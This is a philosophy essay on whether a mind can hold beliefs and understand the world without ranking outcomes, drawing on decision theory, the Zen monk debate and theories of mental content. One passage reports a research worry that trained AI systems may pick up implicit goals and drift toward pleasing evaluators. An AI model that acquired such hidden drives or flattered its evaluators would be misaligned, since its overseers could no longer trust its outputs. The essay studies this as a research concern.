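# Can a Mind Understand the World Without Ranking Its Actions?

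## What would it mean to understand without ranking actions?

A mind does at least two things. It forms a picture of how things are, and it sorts what might happen, or what it might do, into better and worse. Philosophers usually call the first belief and the second desire or preference. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, represents beliefs as probabilities and preferences as utilities. In ordinary human life the two come together. Whether they have to is an old question in the philosophy of mind, and it now matters to some engineers too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that forecasts events and has no preference about which of them happen.

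### An umbrella and a 0.7 chance of rain

Suppose a system gives a credence of 0.7 to rain this afternoon. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The system must either take an umbrella on a long walk or leave it at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* supplies numbers for the possible outcomes: 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 for getting wet. These numbers are utilities. A utility function assigns one to each outcome so that a higher number means a more preferred outcome. The expected utility of an action A is the average of the utilities U(o) of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the action:

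EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

With the umbrella, the system gets a utility of 5 in any weather. Without it, the expected utility is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, so taking the umbrella ranks higher. If every outcome had the same utility, say 5, both actions would have an expected utility of 5 and neither would rank higher.

| | Rain (0.7) | No rain (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utilities: take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
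| Ordinary utilities: leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Equal utilities: take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Equal utilities: leave umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The actions tie, but the system still has a credence of 0.7 in rain, which can be too high or too low and can change with new evidence. The credence just no longer affects the choice. With ordinary utilities, the umbrella is the better option whenever the credence in rain exceeds 0.5, so a neighbour who sees whether the system takes it learns something about what the system expects. With equal utilities, both options have an expected utility of 5 at every credence, so the neighbour can't learn anything about the system's expectations from its choice.

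This arithmetic doesn't prove that such a system could exist, because it takes the credence as given and then makes the utilities equal. Anyone who thinks that a credence consists partly of preferences will object to that step, and will say that the 0.7 in the lower half of the table is no longer anyone's belief.

### What counts as understanding

Understanding here means having a connected model of some part of the world that lets its holder explain, predict and answer what-if questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. An accurate credence about rain falls far short of this, since a person can look out of the window and know that it is raining without knowing why. To understand rain, the umbrella system would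 need a model in which moisture, temperature and pressure depend on one another, and from which it could work out what would have happened had the wind come from the east.

The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the "aha" feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets off the ground when they don't. So the fact that a system feels nothing does not by itself show that it doesn't understand.

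The model has to be *about* the weather, so it is a representation, an inner state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire* (Pearce, 2016) uses the word "content" for the way such a state represents the world as being. Philosophers disagree about where content comes from, and some trace it to the state's biological function, the job evolution selected it to do.

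A preference places one outcome or action above another. It is always comparative, unlike a plain liking, and it belongs to someone, unlike a claim that one thing is objectively better. Philosophers agree less about what sort of state underlies it. *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) describes two long-standing views of desire. On the motivational view, to desire something is to be motivated to get it, while on the evaluative view, it is to see the thing as good. The difference matters here because a mind that nothing could ever move to act would have no desires on the motivational view but might have many on the evaluative one.

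### Direction of fit, and Hume

Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list had butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the notes. Beliefs are like the detective's notes, which should match the world, while desires are like the shopping list, which the world is supposed to match.

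Turning this picture into a definition has proved hard. Michael Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire tends to persist and to push the person to make the desired thing happen. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp 2001) gives the counterexample of a driver on a hot road who sees what looks like a puddle ahead but still believes the road is dry, because the driver does not trust the appearance. Repairing the definition would require adding that the person accepts the perception as accurate, but accepting it is already believing it, so the definition would be circular. The paper also describes a fair-weather fan, whose desire that a team should win disappears once the team starts losing.

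These objections damage direction of fit as an analysis of what belief and desire *are*. They do much less harm to the rough contrast, which is enough for the umbrella case. Pearce challenges the contrast more radically. Pearce thinks desires differ from beliefs only in what they represent, because a desire represents something as rewarding. If that is right, a mind without desires lacks only representations of things as rewarding, rather than a whole kind of mental state.

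David Hume gave the classic account of what reason and desire each contribute to action. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he argued that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". His example is a merchant who wants to pay a debt and go to market, and adds up accounts to find out how much money that will take. The arithmetic alone does not move the merchant to act. We discover causes and effects by reasoning, but if we care about neither the cause nor the effect, the discovery does not motivate us. Modern Humeans extend the claim to every cognitive state. As Law describes their position in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, whatever a person believes, they still need a separate desire to be moved to act. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, among others, disagree. They think that judging something to be good, or judging that there is reason to do it, can move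 a person without a prior desire.

Hume's thesis is about action, and it does not imply that a mind without passions would understand nothing. If anything, Hume assumes the reverse. In a later restatement, he wrote that facts which excite neither desire nor aversion cannot motivate us "whether mistaken or rightly apprehended", which assumes that we can apprehend them rightly. But the thesis does indirectly raise a problem for understanding. Looking out of the window and consulting a barometer are both actions, so if action needs passion, much of finding things out needs it too.

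In a modern example, *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and that a drone with a friendly goal and a bad map may set the pizza down in traffic. So one can change either the goal or the map and keep the other. Concluding that one can also delete the goal and keep the map would be a similar over-reading. Even if a mind can understand the world without any particular preference, it might still need to have some preferences.

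### Four things a mind can lack

"A mind without preferences" is a loose phrase, and people who argue about it often have quite different minds in view.

A mind that cannot act may still have desires. Someone who is totally paralyzed may badly want a drink of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Galen Strawson's example of creatures born unable to act at all but able to feel pleasure and displeasure at how things go. Strawson thinks these creatures would have desires.

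Or it may lack preferences over outcomes, like the umbrella system with equal utilities. That system can walk to the door and pick up the umbrella, but nothing about how the afternoon might turn out favours doing so.

The ranking of a mind's own mental steps is easier to overlook. Before it estimated a 0.7 chance of rain, the system could have checked a barometer, reviewed last week's weather, or stopped at its first guess. Decision theory's standard method for such choices is to calculate how much the extra evidence would improve the final decision. Suppose the system could get a perfect forecast. With ordinary utilities, it would take the umbrella if the forecast were for rain and leave it otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5. Without the forecast the best it can do is 5, so the forecast is worth 1.5. With equal utilities it gets 5 either way, so even a perfect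 forecast is worth nothing. Indifference about outcomes therefore removes one reason to inquire, but it may not remove all of them. The system could still rank its inquiries by epistemic value, meaning their worth in accuracy, information or explanatory power alone. It could also follow a fixed routine and compare nothing.

Finally, a mind may lack feeling. Hume warned against treating a calm mind as one without desires, since some desires cause so little emotion that we know them mainly by their effects. Theorists still disagree about whether a mind with no feeling at all could have desires. On pleasure-based theories, a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure, so a mind that could not feel could not want. On Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, as long as it used its representations in the right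 way to drive learning from reward. Many people find that hard to accept, but no experiment on feeling alone will refute it.

A result about one of these lacks does not settle the others. A patient who stops acting may have stopped wanting things, or may still want them but be unable to turn that into movement. A proof that probabilities can exist without utilities would not show that a mind could direct its own thinking without ranking its next steps.

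### Ultimate rankings, ties and gaps

With ordinary utilities, the system ranks taking the umbrella above leaving it only because of how it ranks getting wet and how likely it thinks rain is. Hume noticed how fragile such derived rankings are: if I will an action only as a means to something, I become indifferent to it once I learn that it does not lead there. An ultimate ranking does not derive from any further aim of the system. To understand without ranking actions, in the sense at issue here, a system must have no ultimate ranking. Even a system that checks the barometer because it wants accuracy for its own sake fails this condition, since it has an ultimate ranking with accuracy at the top.

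A system can represent someone else's ranking without holding it, much as a historian can describe Napoleon's aims without sharing them. If the system's owner hates getting wet, for example, the system can compare 5 with 3 and report that the umbrella is the better choice for the owner.

A system can also lack a top-ranked option in two ways. Under universal indifference, every option ties with every other. Under an absent ranking, the system doesn't compare options at all, so they don't even tie. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a study of methods for matching students to university places, treats indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a preference relation over a finite set of options has a utility function if and only if it is complete (for any two options, the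 agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). Universal indifference meets both conditions, and any constant function represents it, so scoring every option 0 expresses the same attitude as scoring every option 5. An absent ranking is not complete, so no utility function represents it, and the lower half of the umbrella table does not describe it.

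A system that ranks taking and leaving an umbrella equally may look the same from outside as one that never compares them, since either might toss a coin at the door. Suppose each system comes to prefer leaving the umbrella at home over walking under a bus. Transitivity then requires the first system to prefer taking the umbrella over walking under a bus as well, but it doesn't require the second to have any preference between those two actions.

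Some economists would say that a system without a ranking could never act. If preferences are just choices, then anything that chooses has a complete set of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, which means a choice can be made without a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) cautions that some gaps close on reflection because the person had a complete ranking all along but had not yet worked it out, so the preferences were unexamined rather than absent.

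### Training for a goal is not having one

Suppose engineers train a neural network to forecast rain. After each forecast, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the network to reduce it. The error is the learning objective, the quantity that training uses to adjust the network. Low error is also, in a sense, the network's function, which comes from its history, as a thermometer's does. Neither fact shows that the network prefers low error to high error, just as having a function doesn't show that a thermometer prefers the right temperature.

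A system may also show goal-directed behaviour that its designers never specified. Bengio and colleagues call this implicit agency and worry about it. They think it plausible that a model trained to imitate human writing will also pick up human drives, and that rewarding answers for pleasing an evaluator makes the problem worse. If so, one can't tell from a system's learning objective which goals it has, or whether it has any. Levine asks for definitions of *goal* and *belief* precise enough to measure whether an AI system has them, and treats this as work still to be done.

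### Four answers

The main positions differ over how to interpret the 0.7 in the lower half of the table. Some hold that understanding is independent of preference, so a mind could keep the credence and the whole model of the weather behind it while valuing every outcome equally. Bengio and colleagues are relying on something close to this. Others hold that understanding depends on preference by definition, because believing something partly consists in preferring some options to others. Philosophers test this claim with the imaginary case of a monk who has beliefs but no preferences. A third group thinks the dependence is only practical. On this view, nothing in the definitions rules out a mind that understands but has no preferences, but such a mind would never form, or would stop inquiring and break down. And some think that knowing and valuing are a single process under two descriptions,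 in which case we can hold the credence fixed and make all the utilities equal on paper, but could not do this in a mind.

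## Can a mind have beliefs but no preferences?

Many philosophers and statisticians have defined belief by its role in choice. If they are right, a mind without preferences could not have beliefs.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey began this tradition in the 1920s by treating the degree of a belief as a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made the idea more exact by identifying a person's credence with the prices at which they would buy and sell a bet. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both credences and utilities from a person's preferences among actions, provided those preferences are orderly enough. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis asked how to work out a man's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him.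 He proposed looking mainly for the beliefs and desires that would make the man's behaviour rational.

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing, along with one's other beliefs, were true. One reason to define the two together comes from an old objection to behaviourism, the view that mental states are dispositions to behave. As Block recounts it in *Troubles with Functionalism*, a desire for a goal can't be a disposition to do whatever leads to the goal, since the person may not know what leads to it. So a definition of desire has to mention belief. But if someone has no desires, no action satisfies their desires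 better than any other, whether or not it is raining, so Stalnaker's definition doesn't distinguish a belief that it is raining from a belief that it is sunny.

### The betting formula

Suppose Sally would rather have a dollar than nothing, and someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. If p is the proposition that it will rain, her utility for the bet should be its expected utility:

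U(bet) = P(p) × U($1) + (1 − P(p)) × U($0)

Solving for P(p) gives the betting formula:

P(p) = (U(bet) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

If Sally's utility is 4 for nothing, 10 for the dollar and 8 for the bet, then her credence in rain is P(p) = (8 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 2/3. The bet is two thirds of the way from nothing to the dollar on her utility scale. The choice of scale doesn't matter, since adding 100 to all three utilities, or doubling them, still gives 2/3. Deriving credences from utilities isn't circular, because Ramsey found a way to construct the utility scale without measuring beliefs first.

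Now suppose Sally doesn't care about money or anything else, and every outcome has a utility of 5. The bet is then worth 5 as well, and the formula gives (5 − 5) / (5 − 5), or 0/0, which is undefined. The equation it came from, 5 = P(p) × 5 + (1 − P(p)) × 5, is true whatever P(p) is, so it can't determine her credence. The neighbour who watched the umbrella system also failed to find out its credence, but anyone who takes the formula as the definition of credence has to say that there was no credence to find out.

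Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, defends a close tie between credence and preference but agrees that the formula is a poor definition, partly because people probably don't value even simple bets exactly as it requires. The formula does explain why numbers suit beliefs. We can say that one stick is twice as long as another because we can lay two copies of the shorter one end to end, but we can't do that with feelings of confidence. We can, however, place the value someone gives a bet one third or two thirds of the way between nothing and a dollar, and someone else can value a bet at the same point. Elliott thinks preferences best explain how one credence can be twice as strong as another, or how two people can be equally sure of something.

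### What the theorems assume

Savage's result is a representation theorem. Such a theorem lists conditions on preferences and proves that, if they are met, some combination of credences and utilities ranks the options as the preferences do. Stronger theorems also prove that only one set of credences can produce this ranking. In that case, someone who knew all of Sally's preferences, and knew that she followed expected utility theory, could work out all her credences.

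The conditions typically include non-triviality, the requirement that the person prefers at least one thing to another. Savage makes it an axiom. In Ramsey's theory it follows from the way he picks out a credence of one half. Say Sally prefers tea to coffee and doesn't care about coins for their own sake. If she is indifferent between "tea if heads, coffee if tails" and "coffee if heads, tea if tails", her credence in heads is 1/2. The test works only because she prefers tea, since if she liked both drinks equally, she would be indifferent between the two arrangements however biased she thought the coin was. Richard Jeffrey, whose theory ranks propositions, requires that there be a good proposition whose negation is bad.

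So the theorems can't settle whether a believer must have preferences, because they assume a person with at least one preference and prove nothing about anyone else. A mind with an absent ranking is even further outside their scope. It has no utilities to put into the betting formula, so the formula doesn't even give 0/0.

### The Zen monk

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen Buddhist monk who has beliefs but no preferences. Gazing across a valley, he believes that Mount Everest stands on the other side and that K2 does not, but offering him a bet would be no use, "for he is indifferent among all things". If the monk is even conceptually possible, they argued, then any account that ties credence conceptually to preference is false. They concluded that credence is a primitive notion, meaning that we can't define it in more basic terms, though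 we can say a lot about how it relates to evidence and choice.

Many people's first reaction is that no such monk could exist, since he would surely rather see an end to suffering than be kicked in the shins. The description does invite some suspicion. A monk who gazes *peacefully* sounds as if he is enjoying himself, in which case he would rather stay where he is than fall in the river. It is easy to mistake a monk with Hume's calm desires for a monk with none. Eriksson and Hájek need a monk who is no more attached to his peace than to being kicked.

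Elliott wants to save the preference-based view, but he advises its defenders not to rely on this reaction. His argument uses two monks, Zee and Zed, who are both indifferent among all things but have different beliefs. Zee has a credence of 0.7 in some proposition, and Zed has a credence of 0.4. On nearly every decision theory, a person's preferences depend on their credences, their basic desires and perhaps their attitude to risk. If the basic desires are empty, the preferences are empty too, whatever the credences. Zee and Zed therefore have the same preferences, and nobody could recover the difference in their beliefs from those preferences. This refutes a thesis Elliott calls Entailment, that a person's preferences at a given time always settle their credences at that time, but he thinks it refutes nothing more.

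Entailment would face the same problem even if monks were impossible, because the problem also arises for people with ordinary preferences. Elliott calls these people non-denominational monks and warns that the examples are usually complicated and boring, but the umbrella case gives us a simple one. Suppose two people share the ordinary utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and the only actions they can consider are taking the umbrella and leaving it. One has a credence of 0.7 in rain and the other 0.8. Taking it has an expected utility of 5 for both, while leaving it has an expected utility of 3 for the first and 2 for the second. Both rank taking it higher, so you can't tell from their ranking which of them has a credence of 0.7 and which 0.8.

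To tell these two apart, we would have to give them more options to compare, such as bets at many different prices. Savage ensured there were enough options by counting every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world as an act, including acts nobody could perform, and by assuming uncountably many states. Critics have long found these assumptions the least believable parts of the theory. The philosopher James Joyce described the way such theorems get unique credences as mostly "smoke and mirrors".

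### Who ever believed Entailment?

According to Elliott, hardly any of the classic authors did. Ramsey treated beliefs as causes of preferences, and so as distinct from them. Savage wrote that his axioms described an idealized rational person, and he recognized that real people can break them and still have beliefs. Patrick Maher, a more recent defender of the approach, thinks that a set of credences and utilities is correct if it belongs to the interpretation that makes the best sense of a person's preferences. Maher could say that there is no fact about which credences the monk has, or he could add criteria for choosing between the interpretations. Elliott finds the second reply more plausible.

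Lewis had such a criterion, which he called Charity. An interpreter should look for beliefs that would be reasonable for someone with Karl's evidence and life history. Lewis added this to the requirement that the beliefs make Karl's behaviour rational. A monk who has spent years looking at Everest very probably believes that it is there, whatever he wants. Lewis also came to think that an interpretation should fit both the preferences Karl has now and those he would have if he learned various new facts.

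This works fairly well for a single monk, but not for two. New facts won't give Zee or Zed any preferences, so we can't tell their beliefs apart by asking what they would prefer after learning something. Charity can't distinguish them either if they come from the same village and have had the same evidence all their lives. One might object that two people with the same evidence can't reasonably disagree, so at least one monk is irrational. Elliott doesn't see this as a problem, because irrational people have beliefs too.

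### Keeping the beliefs and changing the desires

Elliott proposes asking what each monk would prefer if his beliefs stayed the same and his desires changed. He explains this with a see-through robot called Robo, designed to follow something like expected utility theory. Robo's head contains two compartments, labelled "bel" and "des". Each has many possible settings, and Robo's behaviour depends on both. Different combinations often produce the same behaviour, so watching Robo isn't enough to work out the settings. But suppose we understood the mechanism well enough to know what Robo would prefer under every setting of "des" while "bel" stayed fixed. We would then have a range of possible preferences for each setting of "bel". If different credences always go with different ranges, the range identifies the credence, even when "des" is set so that Robo wants nothing.

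Elliott gives a method for telling any two credences apart, but no formal proof that the ranges always differ, because a proof would depend on the exact decision theory. In this method, Zee and Zed get the same new desires, so that each values a prize at 1, no prize at 0, and a cup of tea at 0.7. They are then offered a bet that wins them the prize if the disputed proposition is true.

| | Zee (credence 0.7) | Zed (credence 0.4) |
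|---|---|---|
| Empty desires: value of the bet | 5 | 5 |
| Empty desires: value of the tea | 5 | 5 |
| New desires: value of the bet | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| New desires: value of the tea | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Preference under the new desires | None | Tea |

Zee is indifferent between the bet and the tea, but Zed prefers the tea. Elliott adds that no other utilities would make Zed's preferences match Zee's across all the options, so the two ranges really differ.

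On this account, a state is a credence of 0.7 because of what it would do if it were combined with desires. It can be that credence even when there are no desires for it to combine with, so the view implies that Zen monks are possible. Eriksson and Hájek were wrong to think that the monk rules out every conceptual tie between credence and preference, but Elliott agrees with them that a mind can have beliefs and no preferences. They disagree about whether we could say what that mind's beliefs were without mentioning preferences it might have had.

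### The other things beliefs do

David Christensen argued in 2001 that it is arbitrary to define belief by its link to preference alone. Someone may do well at a party because she is confident that people will like her, and an athlete may perform badly because he expects to fail. These beliefs affect behaviour without the person weighing pros and cons. Elliott adds the placebo effect and, more importantly, the way beliefs respond to evidence.

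Elliott agrees that a full definition would have to include such roles, but he gives more weight to the connection with preference. In a toy model, three roles, A, B and C, have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a state must score at least 4 to count as a belief. A alone scores 3, as do B and C together, so a state needs A and at least one other role. Elliott suggests that the connection with preference is like A in being necessary but not sufficient.

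The model shows that such a view is consistent, but the conclusion depends on the weights. If each role had a weight of 2, any two would be enough and the connection with preference would be optional. Elliott defends his weights partly by intuition. He imagines a child who has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as if there were one. We would say that the child believes in the werewolf, so we seem to care more about what a belief does than about the evidence for it. This is a fair point about the child, but it tells us less about the monk, who has no behaviour that could conflict with the evidence.

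Elliott's better argument is about measurement. Without preferences, it is unclear what makes a credence 0.7 rather than just "fairly high". Some philosophers answer that comparisons of confidence are enough. Suppose a mind is certain that exactly one of ten raffle tickets will win and is equally confident in each. Its credence in each ticket should be 1/10. If it is exactly as confident of rain as it is that one of tickets 1 to 7 will win, its credence in rain is 0.7. This calculation uses no preferences. Elliott argues against this approach elsewhere. It assumes that the mind's comparisons are rich and orderly, and it doesn't explain what makes one state more confident than another. But Savage's theorem also needed rich and orderly comparisons, so the preference-based view has no obvious advantage in that respect.

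### Weather Watchers

People sometimes discuss Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers alongside the monk. The Weather Watchers are intelligent beings who live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they can't act, and Strawson adds that they aren't even *disposed* to behave.

The Watchers do have preferences. A Watcher who longs for sunshine and dreads hail ranks outcomes as definitely as any farmer does. Since the Watchers have no behaviour, they would show, if they are possible, that a mind can exist without behaviour, but not that it can have beliefs without desires.

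Watchers are still a problem for some of the definitions. Stalnaker defines both belief and desire in terms of dispositions to act, so a Watcher would have neither. De Finetti's buying and selling prices can't measure the credences of a creature that can't trade. Elliott's account is less vulnerable because it allows a preference to be an attitude and not only a disposition to choose. The betting formula can therefore apply to hopes as well as bets. If sun is worth 1 to a Watcher and hail is worth 0, then the prospect of sun if the wind turns east and hail if it doesn't should be worth exactly the Watcher's credence in an east wind.

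Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, sides with Strawson in rejecting the reply that the Watchers have dispositions to act because they would head for the sunshine if they had legs. A paralyzed person is still an agent and may keep many dispositions that never lead to action. But Strawson insists that the conditions that trigger a thing's dispositions can't include turning it into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would already be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, since it would applaud if someone organized it into an opera lover. Milligan would also rule out changes in what a person thinks desirable. Gandhi might have tried to commit serial murder if he had come to believe it was a good idea, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had a murderous disposition.

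Milligan also argues for desires without dispositions using a more everyday example. Someone whose friend has written a paper on the chemistry of a distant planet may sincerely want the paper to be right about the planet, for the friend's sake, although nobody can affect the planet's chemistry. Some of Strawson's critics think his distinction between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one is a quibble. Milligan replies that we need the distinction in ethics, because we judge a person with a vicious disposition more harshly than one who might develop it.

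Functionalists can more easily accept that the Watchers have beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is its role in the cognitive system it belongs to, including its causal relations to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour. Behaviour is only one part of that role. A Watcher's belief that rain is coming can arise from the sight of dark clouds, lead it to expect wet ground and spoil its mood. A functionalist can say that this is enough, just as a state in Elliott's toy model can qualify without playing every part. This reply is harder to give for desires if one agrees with some writers the encyclopedia describes, who think a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce action. Their theory allows that a paralyzed human has desires, since human desires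 evolved to move people about. But it implies that a species that has never moved has none, which is wrong if one shares Strawson's sense that the Watchers want things.

The Watchers also raise the question of what the monk would have to lack. Strawson thinks desire is essentially linked to pleasure and displeasure. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the Watchers are a counterexample to the idea that wanting is a disposition to act, but sees little argument for the link with feeling. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, separates desires that involve feeling from goal states and complains that many philosophers conflate them. If Carruthers is right, a monk who felt no pull towards anything might still have a goal, which is enough for a ranking, so a monk with no preferences would have to lack both goals and desires that involve feeling.

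### Losing preferences and never having had them

To judge how much imagining the monk proves, Elliott borrows David Chalmers's distinction between two senses of "conceivable." In the weaker sense, something is conceivable if we find no contradiction in it, and in the stronger sense, we must be able to picture a situation in which it is true. Elliott sees no obvious contradiction in the monk but doesn't know whether the monk would pass the stronger test after unlimited reflection.

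Even the stronger test would bear only on the *concept* of credence. We can imagine water turning out not to be H2O, even though it is H2O. Similarly, if credences turned out to be by nature states of a system that also assigns values, the monk would be impossible even though the idea of him contains no contradiction. The monk is also no objection to an economist who defines credence by betting prices for convenience, since the economist never claimed to be analysing the ordinary concept. Nor can imagining such a mind show whether anyone could build it or whether it would last.

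The monk is also conscious, which makes it easy to credit him with beliefs. Strawson, in *Mental Reality*, reports a powerful intuition that only a being with experiences can believe or understand anything, and proposes to call a being mental only if it has experiences. He contrasts such beings with machines, beginning with one that sorts circles from squares by letting them drop through holes of different shapes. He admits that this is an intuition and not an argument. But readers who share it may be responding to the monk's consciousness as much as to his beliefs. They would be less willing to credit beliefs to a monk without experience, let alone to a language model, and their reason would have nothing to do with preferences.

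The monk also became indifferent only later in life. He presumably learned the word "mountain" as a child who wanted milk and praise. Under Elliott's finished definition, a human being has a certain credence if they are in a state that plays the right role in a typical, well-functioning human being. The monk's state would lead other people to bet on Everest, so he counts as having the credence. The same reasoning covers neurological patients who lose their motivation.

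Suppose a being has never had a preference and belongs to a species in which nobody has. This makes no difference to Eriksson and Hájek's view, because a primitive notion of credence doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, past or possible. It may make a large difference to Elliott's. No typical member of the species has preferences that could help, so we have to ask what this being would prefer if it had desires. That question has an answer if the being has something like Robo's "des" compartment and the setting happens to be empty. If it has no such compartment, we are asking about a different mind that someone might make out of it. Strawson's rule about the heap of chemicals then seems to apply, which would mean the being has no disposition to prefer anything.

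Elliott could answer that the relevant disposition belongs to the belief state and not to the whole being, as a key's shape belongs to the key. But a locksmith cuts a key to fit a particular lock, and nobody has designed this being's states to work with desires. An engineer could connect desires to the same state in several ways. One way would make the being bet on rain like someone with a credence of 0.7, and another like someone with a credence of 0.4. To say which way was right, we would already need to know what degree of confidence the state represented, and we could learn that only from how the state responds to evidence and what it leads the being to infer.

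## Can thoughts be about the world if nothing matters to the thinker?

A state can't be a credence of 0.7 in rain unless it is about rain, rather than clouds, wet pavements or nothing at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates two questions: what gives a state any content, and what gives it one content rather than another. Many of the leading answers appeal to what the state is for, or to what is at stake for the creature that has it. If these answers are right, and purposes and stakes require preferences, then the Zen monk's thought isn't about Everest, and so isn't a belief.

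### Mistaking a fox for a cat

On the simplest theory of content, a state of Joan's brain represents a cat if and only if states of that kind are always caused by cats. If a small fox puts her in that state one evening, she seems to have mistaken a fox for a cat. But foxes are now among the causes, so on this theory the state must represent something like "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. Any other apparent mistake would widen the content in the same way, so the theory rules out mistakes altogether. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

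A better theory has to count the cat as the right cause and the fox as a wrong one. Causation alone doesn't make this distinction, but purposes might, because a thing can fail to do what it is for.

### Actions that succeed

Frank Ramsey, who measured belief by readiness to act, also linked truth to successful action. This idea grew into success semantics, which holds that a belief is true under the conditions that guarantee the success of actions based on it. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* adds that this must hold whatever desires motivate those actions.

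David Papineau's version starts from desires. A desire's content is the effect it was selected for producing, either by evolution or by learning within a lifetime. A belief gets its content from the desires it works with. Suppose a woman wants food and a belief leads her to go to the fridge. The trip will satisfy her desire if there is food in the fridge, so her belief is that the fridge contains food. If the fridge is empty, the trip fails and the belief is false, but it is still about food in the fridge.

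Her trip also depends on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether she can walk there. Papineau deals with this by comparing different sets of beliefs that have a member in common. Gravity and oxygen are harder to deal with, because the trip requires them and she may have no beliefs about them. Her trip could therefore fail even if everything she believes is true. Several philosophers have revised the theory to meet this objection, but González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that the revisions don't work.

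Credences cause a different problem for a simple success theory. In *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014), Ida has a credence of 0.5 in some proposition and accepts a free bet that pays her $500 if the proposition is false. Her action succeeds when what she half believes is false. The same can happen with the umbrella system. With a credence of 0.4 in rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 6 and taking it has 5, so the system leaves it, which works out best on a dry day. On a simple success theory, its weak belief in rain would count as a belief in dry weather.

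If a mind has no desires, none of its actions can succeed or fail in the relevant sense, so the theory assigns its beliefs no content. Stalnaker's definition of belief had the same problem. We can apply Elliott's remedy here too and ask when the mind's actions would succeed if it had desires. This helps with the monk, who once had desires, but it is much less clear that it helps with a being that has no capacity for them.

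### What the frog's signal is for

Teleological theories, often called teleosemantics, appeal to function instead of success. On the usual account, an organ's function is whatever past organs of that type did that led natural selection to preserve them. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. So something can have a function and fail to perform it, as a theory of error requires. The gland also has its function whether or not anybody wants melatonin.

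The standard test case is a frog. When something small and dark moves across its field of view, the frog's visual system sends a signal and its tongue shoots out. In a pond the target is usually a fly, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at a pellet, which raises the question of whether it has made a mistake.

Fred Dretske's answer begins with indication. A state indicates a fact if, under suitable conditions, the probability of the fact given the state is 1. Nothing can indicate a falsehood, but a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail. Dretske then noticed that a state's function can be hard to determine. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards magnetic north, into mud that is almost free of oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. If the magnets have the function of indicating where there is little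 oxygen, the bacteria have misrepresented the world. But if the function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, the magnets worked correctly. For a time Dretske thought that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing could have states with definite contents.

Ruth Millikan looks at what uses the signal. The frog's visual system produces it, and the system that controls the tongue uses it. The tongue system's function is to feed the frog. It fed the frog's ancestors when the signal coincided with food, so the signal means that there is frog food here now. Snapping at a pellet is therefore a mistake.

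Karen Neander looks at what produces the signal. Evolution can't have selected the visual system for a sensitivity it never had, and frogs' eyes respond to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. On her account, the signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there, which is true of the pellet. A frog can still be wrong on this account. If its thalamus, a relay area in the brain, is damaged, it may snap at the experimenter's hand or its own legs.

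| Theory | What the signal represents | Snapping at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | A fly or a pellet | Correct |
| Dretske's first proposal | Food, or a small dark moving thing | Unclear |
| Millikan | Frog food | A mistake |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Correct |

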